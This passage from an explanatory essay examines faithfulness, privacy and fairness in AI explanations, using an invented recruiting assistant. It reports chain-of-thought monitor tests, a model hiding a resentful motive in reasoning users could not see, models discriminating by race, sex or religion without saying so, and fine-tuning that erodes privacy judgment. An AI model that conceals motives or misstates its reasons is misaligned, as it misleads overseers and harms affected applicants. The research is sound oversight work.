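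But this test was easy, and it doesn't show that the chain of thought helped. The monitor had the correct answers, and every changed case ended in the hinted option, so a rule based only on the final answer also classified all 22 correctly.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues provide better evidence that faithfulness and monitorability can diverge, because they measured both in the same models. Training for shorter reasoning usually made the text less useful for predicting the model's other answers. However, a monitor remained about as good at detecting when a user's views, or a remark that most colleagues favoured a certain diagnosis, had changed the answer. A model can admit such an influence in one sentence, so the admission can survive a large cut in length, although very heavy compression sometimes removed it.

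### Stating what the evidence supports

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should attach a "licensing statement", a term that refers to evidence and not to law. The statement lists the property claimed, the tier and material examined, and each link between the evidence and the claim. A link is supported if tests back it, unsupported if tests have failed to back it, and assumed if nobody has tested it. A conclusion is ruled out if it needs an unsupported link. If it relies on an assumed link, it is conditional, and the statement should explain how to test that link.

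The paper's example is a university that audits a tutoring assistant, using the results of the professor study. Tests did not establish that the reasoning text reflects the model's computation, so the university should not present that text to students as an account of how the model reached its answer. Nobody tested whether the answer depends on the stated reasoning, so that dependence is an assumption. The monitor passed its test, so the university may use it to flag swayed answers in similar cases. This use is limited because the monitor had an answer key, and a tutor's everyday questions often won't come with one.

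The same format works for the recruiting assistant's report to the manager. In this invented example, the company has checked the log and the mail server but has not repeated the screening.

| Claim in the report | Status | What the manager may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reviewed all 200 applications | Supported, because the log shows that it opened every file | It had access to every application, though it may not have read each one in full |
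| It chose the ten for their project experience | Assumed, until someone repeats the screening with that experience removed | This may be the reason |
| All ten have their invitations | Unsupported, because two messages bounced | Someone needs to contact two candidates |

The main benefit of such a table is that it keeps readers from trusting an untested claim about reasons just because a claim about the log has been verified. Filling one in for every email would take far too long, so a company would have to reserve them for important decisions or for the design of the assistant as a whole.

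### One record and several explanations

The manager could ask for the complete log instead of a report. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of a web agent, each with 12 participants. Participants struggled with the detailed record of steps and missed small but important errors. Summaries of the overall process were easier to follow but could hide mistakes in individual steps. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

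The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before. *HANSEL* (2026) similarly warns that more explanation can take up users' time without improving their decisions.

Another approach is to show users only the decisions they might want to reverse. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether eight models could identify such decisions and find the evidence for them. In one part of the test, the models read real coding sessions up to the point where the user objected to something, such as the deletion of saved data. Organizing the log into linked groups of actions improved most results, but no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure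 in that part. The test also relies on objections that users made, so it can't include decisions that nobody noticed.

These studies mostly concern people who delegate work to an agent and then check it. Ines did not delegate any work. She, the assistant's developer and an auditor all need different information than the hiring manager does.

| Reader | Main question | What the explanation should contain |
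|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Can I act on this shortlist? | Unfinished work, doubtful choices and the evidence for each |
| Ines | Why was I left out, and was the information about me right? | The facts about her that counted, and a way to correct them |
| Developer | Which step went wrong, and will it happen again? | The full log, the chain of thought and the means to repeat the run with changes |
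| Auditor | Does the company's account hold up across many applicants? | Logs from many runs that the assistant can't edit, and the tests behind each stated reason |

No single text can serve all four readers. An account detailed enough for the developer would overwhelm the manager and include information about other applicants that Ines has no right to see. A text short enough for Ines would leave the auditor with nothing to check.

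The four explanations can still draw on one record. In the framework of Vineis and colleagues, a structured report comes between the log and the plain account, and each entry in the report cites the part of the log that supports it. A company could write several accounts from the same entries, which would make contradictions between the accounts easier to find. It would also need to add the results of any repeated runs, because the log alone can't establish why the agent acted as it did.

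The accounts can differ in detail, but they should give the same reason for the same decision. Suppose the manager reads that Ines has never run a project, while Ines reads only that the competition was strong. Both statements might match the assistant's records. But if she did run a project and the assistant overlooked it, only the manager's version would have let her correct the mistake.

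## Where privacy, fairness and faithfulness conflict

The company can't always give an applicant and the hiring manager the same reason for a rejection. If a former employer's confidential reference was decisive, a faithful explanation would reveal to the applicant what the employer wrote. Fairness can conflict with privacy too, because the company needs to know applicants' ethnicity to check whether the assistant treats ethnic groups equally.

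### Sensitive data for fairness audits

Not collecting data on applicants' ethnicity protects their privacy but makes a biased screener harder to detect. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) gives the example of creditors, who are generally not allowed to collect demographic information about applicants, and argues that this restriction supports discrimination in mortgage lending.

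Name-swapping tests don't need this data, but they can miss a rule that excludes many more qualified people from one group than from another, as in the earlier example of employment gaps. To find that disparity, an auditor needs to know each real applicant's group.

Contextual integrity, which judges an information flow by the norms of its context, can allow this. The verdicts below come from applying it to four ways of handling applicants' ethnicity.

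| Information flow | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Applicants fill in a voluntary form for an auditor, who reports only group totals | Appropriate, because it helps the company choose on merit and nobody who selects applicants sees the form |
| The assistant can open the forms while it screens applications | Inappropriate, because applicants gave the information to check decisions, not to make them |
| The auditor has a model guess ethnicity from CVs without telling applicants | Usually inappropriate, because applicants can't refuse or correct a wrong guess |
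| The auditor gives the manager the selection rate for a group with one member | Inappropriate, because the figure describes one identifiable person |

European law now sets similar conditions. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that a new provision of the EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if synthetic or anonymized data would not work. Providers must also limit reuse, keep the data secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The new provision also gives this permission, with conditions, to companies that use AI systems and to providers of other AI systems.

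According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, EU data protection authorities warned during the drafting that the changes must not lower the protection of fundamental rights. The digital rights network EDRi says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final text weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. The deletion rule may be hard to apply to the recruiting assistant. If its vendor updates the model every few months, the company could argue that it always has a new bias to look for and never has to delete the sensitive data.

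Difference awareness, the ability to treat groups differently when the context calls for it, also requires sensitive information. An applicant who asks whether she can wear a hijab to her interview supplies that information herself, and the assistant can use it to answer her. It should not infer other applicants' religion from their names to offer them the same advice, or keep her question in memory for the next hiring round.

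### Differential privacy and small groups

An auditor could protect audit results with differential privacy, but the noise it adds would affect small groups most. Suppose the noise adds 10 to each group's interview count. If 100 of 1,000 applicants in a large group get interviews, the reported rate rises from 10% to 11%. If 5 of 50 applicants in a small group get interviews, it rises from 10% to 30%.

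Private training can have a similar effect. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) recounts a 2019 finding that DP-SGD, the standard method, reduced accuracy more for some groups than for others. One reason is that DP-SGD shrinks gradients above a set limit, and examples the model predicts badly tend to have large gradients. With a limit of 1, it would cut a gradient of 4 to 1 and leave a gradient of 0.8 unchanged. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives this effect mathematically for small networks. It also traces the effect to a group's small share of the data and to differences in the size of the features the network learns from.

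Researchers disagree about how much of the loss developers can avoid. One later study attributed it to reusing settings that suit non-private training. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* points out that the evidence for a similar claim used AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, and that gaps in accuracy may behave differently. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) reports significantly better accuracy for the worst-performing class when the limit on gradients has a minimum.

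The evidence for language models is mixed. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found that training with differential privacy reduced stereotyping in tests that compare the probabilities a model assigns to different sentences. It did not consistently reduce stereotyping in the text the models wrote or in their answers to questions.

Privacy and fairness can also conflict in theory. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* cites a theorem that only a trivial classifier, one that gives everyone the same answer, can satisfy both pure differential privacy (δ = 0) and exact group fairness. Under pure differential privacy, changing one record can make a possible output less likely but never impossible. Any classifier that training could produce from one database could therefore also result from every other database. Guaranteeing exact fairness would require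 all of these classifiers to be fair on every database, and only trivial classifiers are. Approximate fairness remains possible.

### When the reason is confidential

Suppose a former employer tells the company in confidence that an applicant, Daniel, left after a disciplinary hearing, and the assistant drops him from the shortlist for that reason. The company might want its explanation to meet three conditions:

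1. It names every factor that decided the outcome, which is the completeness condition for a faithful explanation.
2. Every reader gets the same explanation.
3. No reader learns anything that the norms of hiring keep from them.

If the reference was decisive and Daniel isn't allowed to know what it said, the company can meet any two of these requirements but not all three.

The conflict disappears if the confidential fact plays no part in the decision. This is the right solution for Ines's hospital appointment, which should never count against her. If the company keeps the appointment out of the screening, it can explain its decision completely without mentioning the appointment. But employers are normally entitled to consider references, so this solution doesn't work in Daniel's case.

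The company could instead reconsider the norm. Daniel can't correct a false accusation he never sees, and his interest in correcting it may outweigh the benefit of frank references. The company could tell future referees that applicants will see any serious accusation, but that wouldn't entitle it to break its promise to Daniel's former employer.

A third option is to give everyone an incomplete explanation, with an honest notice that one decisive factor is confidential.

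Even that notice can reveal something about the applicant. Suppose the company withholds a criminal record from 5 of its 200 explanations and something less serious from another 15. A reader who sees the notice can raise their estimate that the applicant has a relevant criminal record from 2.5% to 25%. Adding the notice to all 200 explanations would prevent this inference, but then Daniel would learn nothing from it.

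Finally, the explanation could depend on the reader. The manager, who is allowed to see references, would get the full reason, and Daniel would get the version with the notice. This seems the best solution in his case, as long as an auditor who can see both versions checks that they agree.

The assistant should not be free to decide what the shorter version leaves out. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a model that was told users couldn't see its reasoning. When it discussed a list of great scientists, its hidden reasoning referred to an earlier decision to exclude Einstein out of "personal resentment toward humanity". The paper treats this as concealment and warns that models may learn to keep such motives out of their explanations to users. It would be safer for the company to set rules in advance for what each reader may see.

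### Private data in the reasoning text

An auditor might want to read the assistant's chain of thought as well as its explanations, but that text can contain a great deal of private data. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave eight reasoning models invented user profiles and asked whether to share particular facts, such as the user's age when booking a restaurant. They told the models to replace personal data in their reasoning with placeholders. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the reasoning texts contained personal data anyway, and at most 5.4% contained a placeholder. In about three quarters of the leaks examined, the model had simply written down the fact it was considering.

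This matters even if the company hides the reasoning, because some of it leaked into the final answer in 5.55% of cases on average. In 24.7% of cases, an attacker who asked a model to repeat its reasoning got at least one fact that a similar attack on the prompt had missed.

When models reasoned at greater length, their answers became more private, but their reasoning contained private data more often. Green and colleagues forced three models to write 1,050 tokens of reasoning instead of 175. The privacy score of the answers rose by about 10 percentage points, and the share of reasoning texts with private data rose by about 12 points.

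Removing private details from a model's reasoning can make the model less useful. When the researchers replaced these details before the model answered, its answers leaked slightly less, but the share of appropriate facts it provided fell by 8 points on average. In *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) report much smaller losses. They found that instructions worked best for the strongest models, while weaker ones needed further training.

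Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, trained models to follow instructions about their reasoning. The training examples asked for things like reasoning in bullet points or in the voice of Albert Einstein, and did not mention privacy. The researchers then tested whether the models could guard information with a password without writing the password or the information in their reasoning. The last row of the table comes from a separate mathematics test.

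| Measure | Qwen 3 14B, before → after | Phi 4 14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning reveals nothing secret | 11.8% → 90.0% | 74.6% → 92.3% |
| Answer does not reveal the password | 99.9% → 99.2% | 74.0% → 86.6% |
| Gives the information to someone with the password | 73.3% → 83.1% | 48.7% → 49.9% |
| Solves mathematics problems | 45.0% → 28.0% | 40.7% → 25.8% |

The method worsened privacy in the smallest of the six models on the password test. Puerto and colleagues suspect that their small training set explains some of the losses.

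Reasoning that leaves out private details can still be faithful. For example, "The user's age is irrelevant to this booking" reports how the model treated the age without giving the number. But a placeholder doesn't help if the kind of fact is itself the secret, as with Daniel's disciplinary hearing. A model might also stop writing a fact down but keep using it. These experiments measured leaks and usefulness, so they don't show whether the more private reasoning still reported what influenced the answer. Puerto and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning partly because earlier work had found that penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide misbehaviour.

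### Discrimination that the stated reasons leave out

Models already fail to mention, in their reasoning, influences that a fairness auditor would most want to know about. In one of Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the signals of race or sex changed, and its reasoning did not acknowledge race or sex in any of these cases.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such hidden influences. One language model read sample applications and proposed factors that might affect decisions. The researchers then created two versions of each application that differed in one factor, and gave both to the model being tested. They counted a factor as hidden if it significantly changed decisions but the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

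A test of seven models covered hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models had a hidden preference for women and five for applicants with signs of Black identity, mostly names. The effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In two applications that differed only in the applicant's religion, it treated the same debts as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

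To test the method, the researchers told a model to apply certain biases without mentioning them in its reasoning. The method found 85% of them. But it can only find factors that the first model proposes, and some hidden factors may be legitimate, though an employer would struggle to defend the use of race or sex.

A model may discriminate partly through the reasons it states. *Thought Branches* (2025) estimated that, on average, 77.5% of the effect of ethnicity and gender on hiring decisions came through sentences in the model's reasoning, such as remarks that a candidate was overqualified. The estimate was statistically significant for only five of eight CVs, but it suggests that an auditor could confirm that "overqualified" led to a rejection and still miss that the model applied the word more readily to one group.

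A fairness audit therefore has to change the applications and compare the decisions. Reading the models' reasons can only supplement this, and privacy rules could make those reasons less informative. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, sometimes adding that they were irrelevant. Training it to leave such details out would better protect applicants' privacy, but auditors would lose a clue about what to test.

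### A causal model for every aim

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* that these conflicts have a common structure, in which each aim requires a model's behaviour to stay stable under a different kind of change.

| Aim | Change under which behaviour should be stable |
|---|---|
| Fairness | A person's protected attribute is different |
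| Privacy | One person's record joins or leaves the training data |
| Robustness | The model moves to a new setting, such as another hospital |
| Explainability | Irrelevant facts change (relevant ones should have predictable effects) |

Conflicts arise when developers require a model's predictions to stay stable without considering why they vary. For example, if a medical prediction may not vary with age, the model has to ignore laboratory results that differ with age for sound medical reasons. A causal model separates the paths by which age affects the prediction, so developers can block the unfair ones and keep the rest.

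The researchers illustrate this with 6,000 simulated cases in which a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects the outcome in three ways: directly, through laboratory results, and through insurance type. Only the path through laboratory results counts as legitimate. Adding noise to every feature reduced accuracy without fully hiding patients' insurance type. A statistical fairness constraint weakened the legitimate path along with the unfair ones. A model that used only laboratory results and the hospital's identity did best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. Another method, which used less causal knowledge but trained on data from more hospitals, did best at a hospital whose data neither had trained on.

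This is weak evidence for a general solution, as the researchers largely acknowledge. They gave the winning model the true causal graph and tested only one set of numerical assumptions. The model was guaranteed a perfect explainability score, because the score measured how much of the prediction came from approved features and the model had no others. The score also doesn't measure faithfulness, since a model could use only approved features and still misreport how it used them. Fairness and privacy improved together because both depended on insurance type. The paper defines privacy as stability when a record is added or removed, but its privacy test measured whether an attacker could infer a patient's insurance.

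The proposal could plausibly be used for shortlisting, since Yu and colleagues built a causal model of CVs. It would be harder to apply to the assistant's emails, which have no fixed list of variables to put in a graph. Binkyte and colleagues accept that a complete graph is impractical for foundation models. They suggest using partial graphs for particular behaviours, or training on varied and altered examples. Training on such examples offers weaker guarantees, because the model may learn to rely on a misleading pattern if every example comes from a setting with that pattern.

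A causal graph also can't establish which paths are acceptable. The paper acknowledges that people may consider a real causal relationship unfair to use. Contextual integrity raises the same difficulty. A developer could require the assistant's messages to the hiring manager to stay the same whether or not Ines has a hospital appointment, but someone must first decide that the manager shouldn't know about the appointment.

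When that decision is clear, blocking one path can serve all three requirements. If the appointment can't affect the screening, Ines's health plays no part in it, applicants aren't penalised for having been ill, and the manager can get a complete explanation that doesn't reveal her health. The company could use a causal model to confirm that Daniel lost his place because of the reference, but it would still have to decide what to tell him.

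## Who sets the standard for each context, and who checks it

Every remedy in Ines's case assumes that somebody has already decided the hiring manager shouldn't know about her hospital appointment. If Anthis and colleagues are right that no general-purpose model can satisfy a fairness definition in all its uses, people will have to make such decisions one context at a time. The table lists four sources the standard for a context could come from. A deployer is an organization that puts an AI system to use, such as the hiring company.

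| Source of the standard | Who decides | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for components | A regulator, a standards body or the developer | Test each component against the rule |
| Standards written by deployers | The company that uses the system | Compare the system's conduct with the written standard |
| Standards learned by the model | The people whose judgments it learned from, and whoever chose them | Test the model on new cases |
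| Duties to disclose and evaluate | Nobody in advance | Read the disclosures and repeat the evaluations |

### Fixed rules for components

Liu's audience rule lets an agent use a private memory only if everyone present was also there when the agent recorded it. This is a fixed rule for one component. The best argument for fixed rules is that people who disagree about privacy can still agree on whether a system follows them. Fixed rules also work equally well no matter how many times the system runs.

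Their main weakness is that a rule fits only the cases its writers had in mind. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* gives the example of a rule requiring each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of every other group's. The earlier shortlist of seven people from group 1 and three from group 2 would fail, because the second rate is 43% of the first, even though the assistant chose almost the same share of qualified applicants from each group. When the same assistant writes emails, there are no selection rates to compare. Dwork and Ilvento showed that components that each pass their own test can still form an unfair system.

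### Standards written by deployers

The hiring company knows what the job requires, what it has told applicants and which colleague arranges support for people with medical needs, so it can write a standard that no regulator could, such as "health information goes only to that colleague, and only until the interview is over".

But the company also has an interest in the result. It could just as easily write a standard that tells the assistant to remember everything about past applicants "for continuity", and the applicants would have no say. Smaller companies would probably adopt whatever the vendor suggested, so one vendor's preferences could become the standard for thousands of employers. Publishing the standard would help, because applicants and auditors could then object to it.

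A written standard also has no effect unless the model follows it, and a company can damage a model's judgment while trying to improve its service.

### Standards learned from human judgments

A model that has learned from many human judgments can handle situations that no rule anticipated. Tamber and colleagues showed that such training can reduce leaks without making messages less useful. The choice of judges matters because people disagree about privacy norms. The model may also lose what it has learned.

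Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, studied what happens when developers fine-tune a model on harmless data. They define privacy collapse as a rise in the average probability of an inappropriate disclosure,

E[P_after(leak | C) − P_before(leak | C)] > τ

while scores on standard tests of ability and safety stay nearly the same. Here C is the sensitive material available to the model, and τ is a threshold above zero.

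The main experiment used 3,000 generated office requests, each with two equally effective replies. In the "helpful" version, the assistant decided for itself which emails, files and notes to use, while in the control version it asked the user before using them. Neither version included anything that violated anyone's privacy. In one example, a user asks about their last appointment. Both replies give the doctor's name and the time, but the helpful one adds that the assistant had noted the user's back pain and found some articles about it.

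The researchers fine-tuned six models on each version and tested them on the 493 scenarios of PrivacyLens, which have little to do with office work. The table shows the percentage of scenarios each model handled correctly.

| Model | Before | After helpful data | After control data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 5.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5% | 50.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11.9% | 79.3% |
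| GPT-4o mini | 84.2% | 1.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 39.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4% | 24.6% | 62.0% |

Goel and colleagues report that the control data caused a negligible loss of less than 1.5%, but three models in their own results lost 10 to 16 percentage points, so fine-tuning itself seems to do some harm. Still, every model scored at least 26 points lower after the helpful data than after the control data. On CIMemories, which tests persistent memory, the helpful data reduced scores by a smaller 15% on average.

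GPT-4o mini's 1.6% is much worse than chance, which suggests that it had learned to prefer sharing over withholding. An analysis of Llama 3 8B also suggests that fine-tuning taught this preference. In the last layers, the original model came to favour withholding, while the fine-tuned model came to favour sharing. Fine-tuning hardly changed the model's internal representation of common-sense questions.

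Ordinary datasets had smaller effects. These are the relative changes in PrivacyLens scores for two models:

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about emotional situations | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| The same, with irrelevant demographic details about the user | −33.3% | −22.1% |
| Customer support conversations | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Computer code that prints its internal variables | −20.2% | −18.8% |

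School mathematics problems caused almost no loss. The result for code is the most surprising, because the data contained no personal information. Goel and colleagues suspect that the models learned to treat any available information as acceptable to show.

The usual checks would have missed this. After training on the emotional or customer support conversations, the models' scores on a test of harmful agent tasks changed by at most 2%, and their general knowledge scores held steady or improved. The recruiting assistant's vendor could fine-tune it on friendly emails from good coordinators, see excellent results and release a version that tells managers about hospital appointments.

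Developers can limit the damage by changing the training data. Removing the 10% of emotional conversations that most pushed GPT-4o mini away from withholding information reduced its loss from 24.3% to 14.9%. Replacing half of the helpful office data with control data reduced the loss from 98.1% to 65.0%, which is still severe. Showing the models up to 256 helpful examples in a prompt, without training, had no significant effect.

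The experiments used supervised fine-tuning of models that are now old, so newer models may be more robust. But the results are a good reason to repeat privacy tests after every round of fine-tuning, including rounds unrelated to privacy.

### Duties to disclose and evaluate

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* argues that regulators can't prescribe fair outcomes for a model whose uses they don't know, but they can set rules for how companies gather information. Removing bias from the model in advance could be harmful, because a model that could no longer produce racist language might be unable to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning homes.

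The proposal asks providers, the companies that supply general-purpose models, to study how their development decisions affect fairness in later uses, or to reveal enough for outsiders to do so. It also asks them to disclose which deployers use their models and in what fields.

The second duty addresses a problem that no single employer can see. Suppose ten employers' screeners each wrongly reject one in ten qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, almost no qualified applicants would be wrongly rejected by all ten, but if all ten employers use the same model in the same way, the same tenth of them could be rejected everywhere.

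Deployers should disclose which social groups their users belong to, how the system stores and uses personal history, and what they use the system for, including any changes to the model. Not all of this has to be public. For example, auditors could hold the group data, and each user could see the details of their own personalization.

Deployers should also evaluate their systems in several ways, because each method misses something:

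| Stage and data | By the company | By outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, artificial data | Benchmarks | Rewards for finding faults |
| Before release, real data | Tests on historical cases | Compliance audits |
| After release, artificial data | Simulations | Public attempts to provoke failures |
| After release, real data | Comparisons of two live versions | Incident reports |

Incident reports depend on people noticing the harm. Ines never sees the paragraph the assistant writes about her, so she can't report that it was lukewarm.

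The strongest case for these duties is that they apply before anyone knows the context and produce the evidence the other three approaches need. Their main weakness is that information alone doesn't correct anything. An evaluation may find that the assistant describes women as warmer than men, but someone still has to decide whether that is unfair and, if so, make the company change it. The paper acknowledges that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability, that it can expose vulnerable people to surveillance, and that heavy duties could favour large companies. It therefore proposes that requirements depend on how severe and widespread the possible harm is, who would suffer it and whether they can avoid the system. Hiring software would face stricter requirements, since few applicants can refuse software an employer uses.

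### Purposes and decisions in law

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, organizations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Under Article 6, compatibility depends partly on the context of collection and the consequences for the person. Ines explained her absence so that the company could move an interview. Using that explanation to rank her a year later would be hard to defend, and Article 9 imposes further conditions on health data.

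A general-purpose model has no purpose of this kind until someone gives it a task, and an agent then makes many of the choices itself. *Minding Mindful Machines* (Berrick, 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to forecast a product's sales. The agent may decide that it needs two years of figures and, if it can't find them, search other documents. The company can state the purpose of the forecast in advance, but it can't list everything the agent will open to produce it.

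Discrimination law depends on how an organization treats people. EU law on equal treatment at work covers selection criteria and recruitment conditions. An employer breaks it by treating someone worse because of a protected trait, or by applying an unjustified rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A model's association between a trait and incompetence is not treatment in itself, so liability usually begins when an employer uses the model, although the Workday case shows that American courts may also consider claims against the vendor. The GDPR's right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions likewise applies only when there is a decision to explain.

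When an AI system has no fixed purpose, the EU's AI Act relies on what the provider says it is for. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as high-risk. But the provider of a general office agent may never mention recruitment in its manual.

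Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose AI system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding use in recruitment in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the system screening CVs. The provider makes the first assessment, and national authorities supervise it. If the provider does exclude recruitment and a company uses the system to rank applicants anyway, the company can take on the provider's legal duties. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published this version for consultation.

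The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human review does not change the classification under the draft. According to the disclosure paper, New York City's law on hiring tools instead exempted those with human oversight, although studies show that such oversight often fails to prevent bias.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons are that technical standards and guidance were late and that countries had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time.

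Systems on the market before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The text does not make clear whether fine-tuning counts as such a change. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that it should when it changes how a system handles private information, but a vendor could easily regard 3,000 extra training examples as routine maintenance.

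The new regulation permits deployers to use sensitive data in bias tests but does not require them to run any. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents from a provider or deployer through the national authority that supervises AI products. For the systems it supervises itself, the EU's AI Office can order access and explanations, inspect premises and impose fines.

The GDPR and discrimination law already apply to the recruiting assistant. This regulation leaves the GDPR unchanged, apart from provisions such as the one on bias testing. The Commission's original package of November 2025 also proposed amendments to the GDPR (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

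### Deciding which context applies

All four approaches face a regress objection. Before anyone can apply the standard for a context, someone or something has to decide which context it is. That decision can be wrong, unfair or unexplained, so it seems to need its own standard, and so on without end.

Suppose Ines applies again and writes, "My treatment leaves me exhausted by the afternoon, so could I have a morning interview? I can tell you then about the software project I led last year." This is a recruiting message because it gives evidence of the experience the job requires. It may also be a request for a medical accommodation, and EU law requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants unless the burden would be disproportionate.

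| How the assistant treats the message | What the manager learns | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| As a recruiting message | Everything | The manager learns about the treatment |
| As an accommodation request | Nothing, because it goes only to the support colleague | The project doesn't count in her favour |
| As both | The project and the morning time | The assistant may divide the message badly |

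The second mistake also undermines the explanation. If the manager rejects Ines for lack of project experience, that reason accurately describes the manager's thinking but omits the real cause, which was how the assistant sorted her message. In the kind of statement Li and colleagues propose, correct sorting would be an assumed link until someone tested it.

Sorting can be unfair as well as inaccurate. Suppose the assistant recognizes 95% of accommodation requests that use a formal phrase such as "reasonable adjustment" and 70% of those that don't. If 80 of 100 requests from native speakers use such a phrase but only 40 of 100 from other applicants do, the assistant misses 10 requests from the first group and 20 from the second.

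The objection is right that no method can guarantee the correct context, but the same is true when a human coordinator opens the same email. Employers deal with this by giving someone responsibility for the decision and letting other people challenge it, rather than concluding that confidentiality is impossible.

The sorting decision is also much narrower than the assistant's work as a whole. It has a known population and a few possible outputs, so the classical definitions of fairness apply. The comparison of missed requests tests for equal opportunity, the weaker form of equalized odds. An auditor can also change a phrase and see whether the message is sorted differently. People still have to label the test messages, and they may disagree about some, so the regress ends with a human judgment that others can inspect and dispute.

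The company can also reduce the harm from mistakes. It can add a missing project to Ines's file until it draws up the shortlist, but it can't make a manager forget about her treatment. When the assistant is unsure, it should withhold the health information, pass on the rest and ask Ines to confirm. This default works only if she has time to reply before the decision and the assistant tells her what it sent and to whom.
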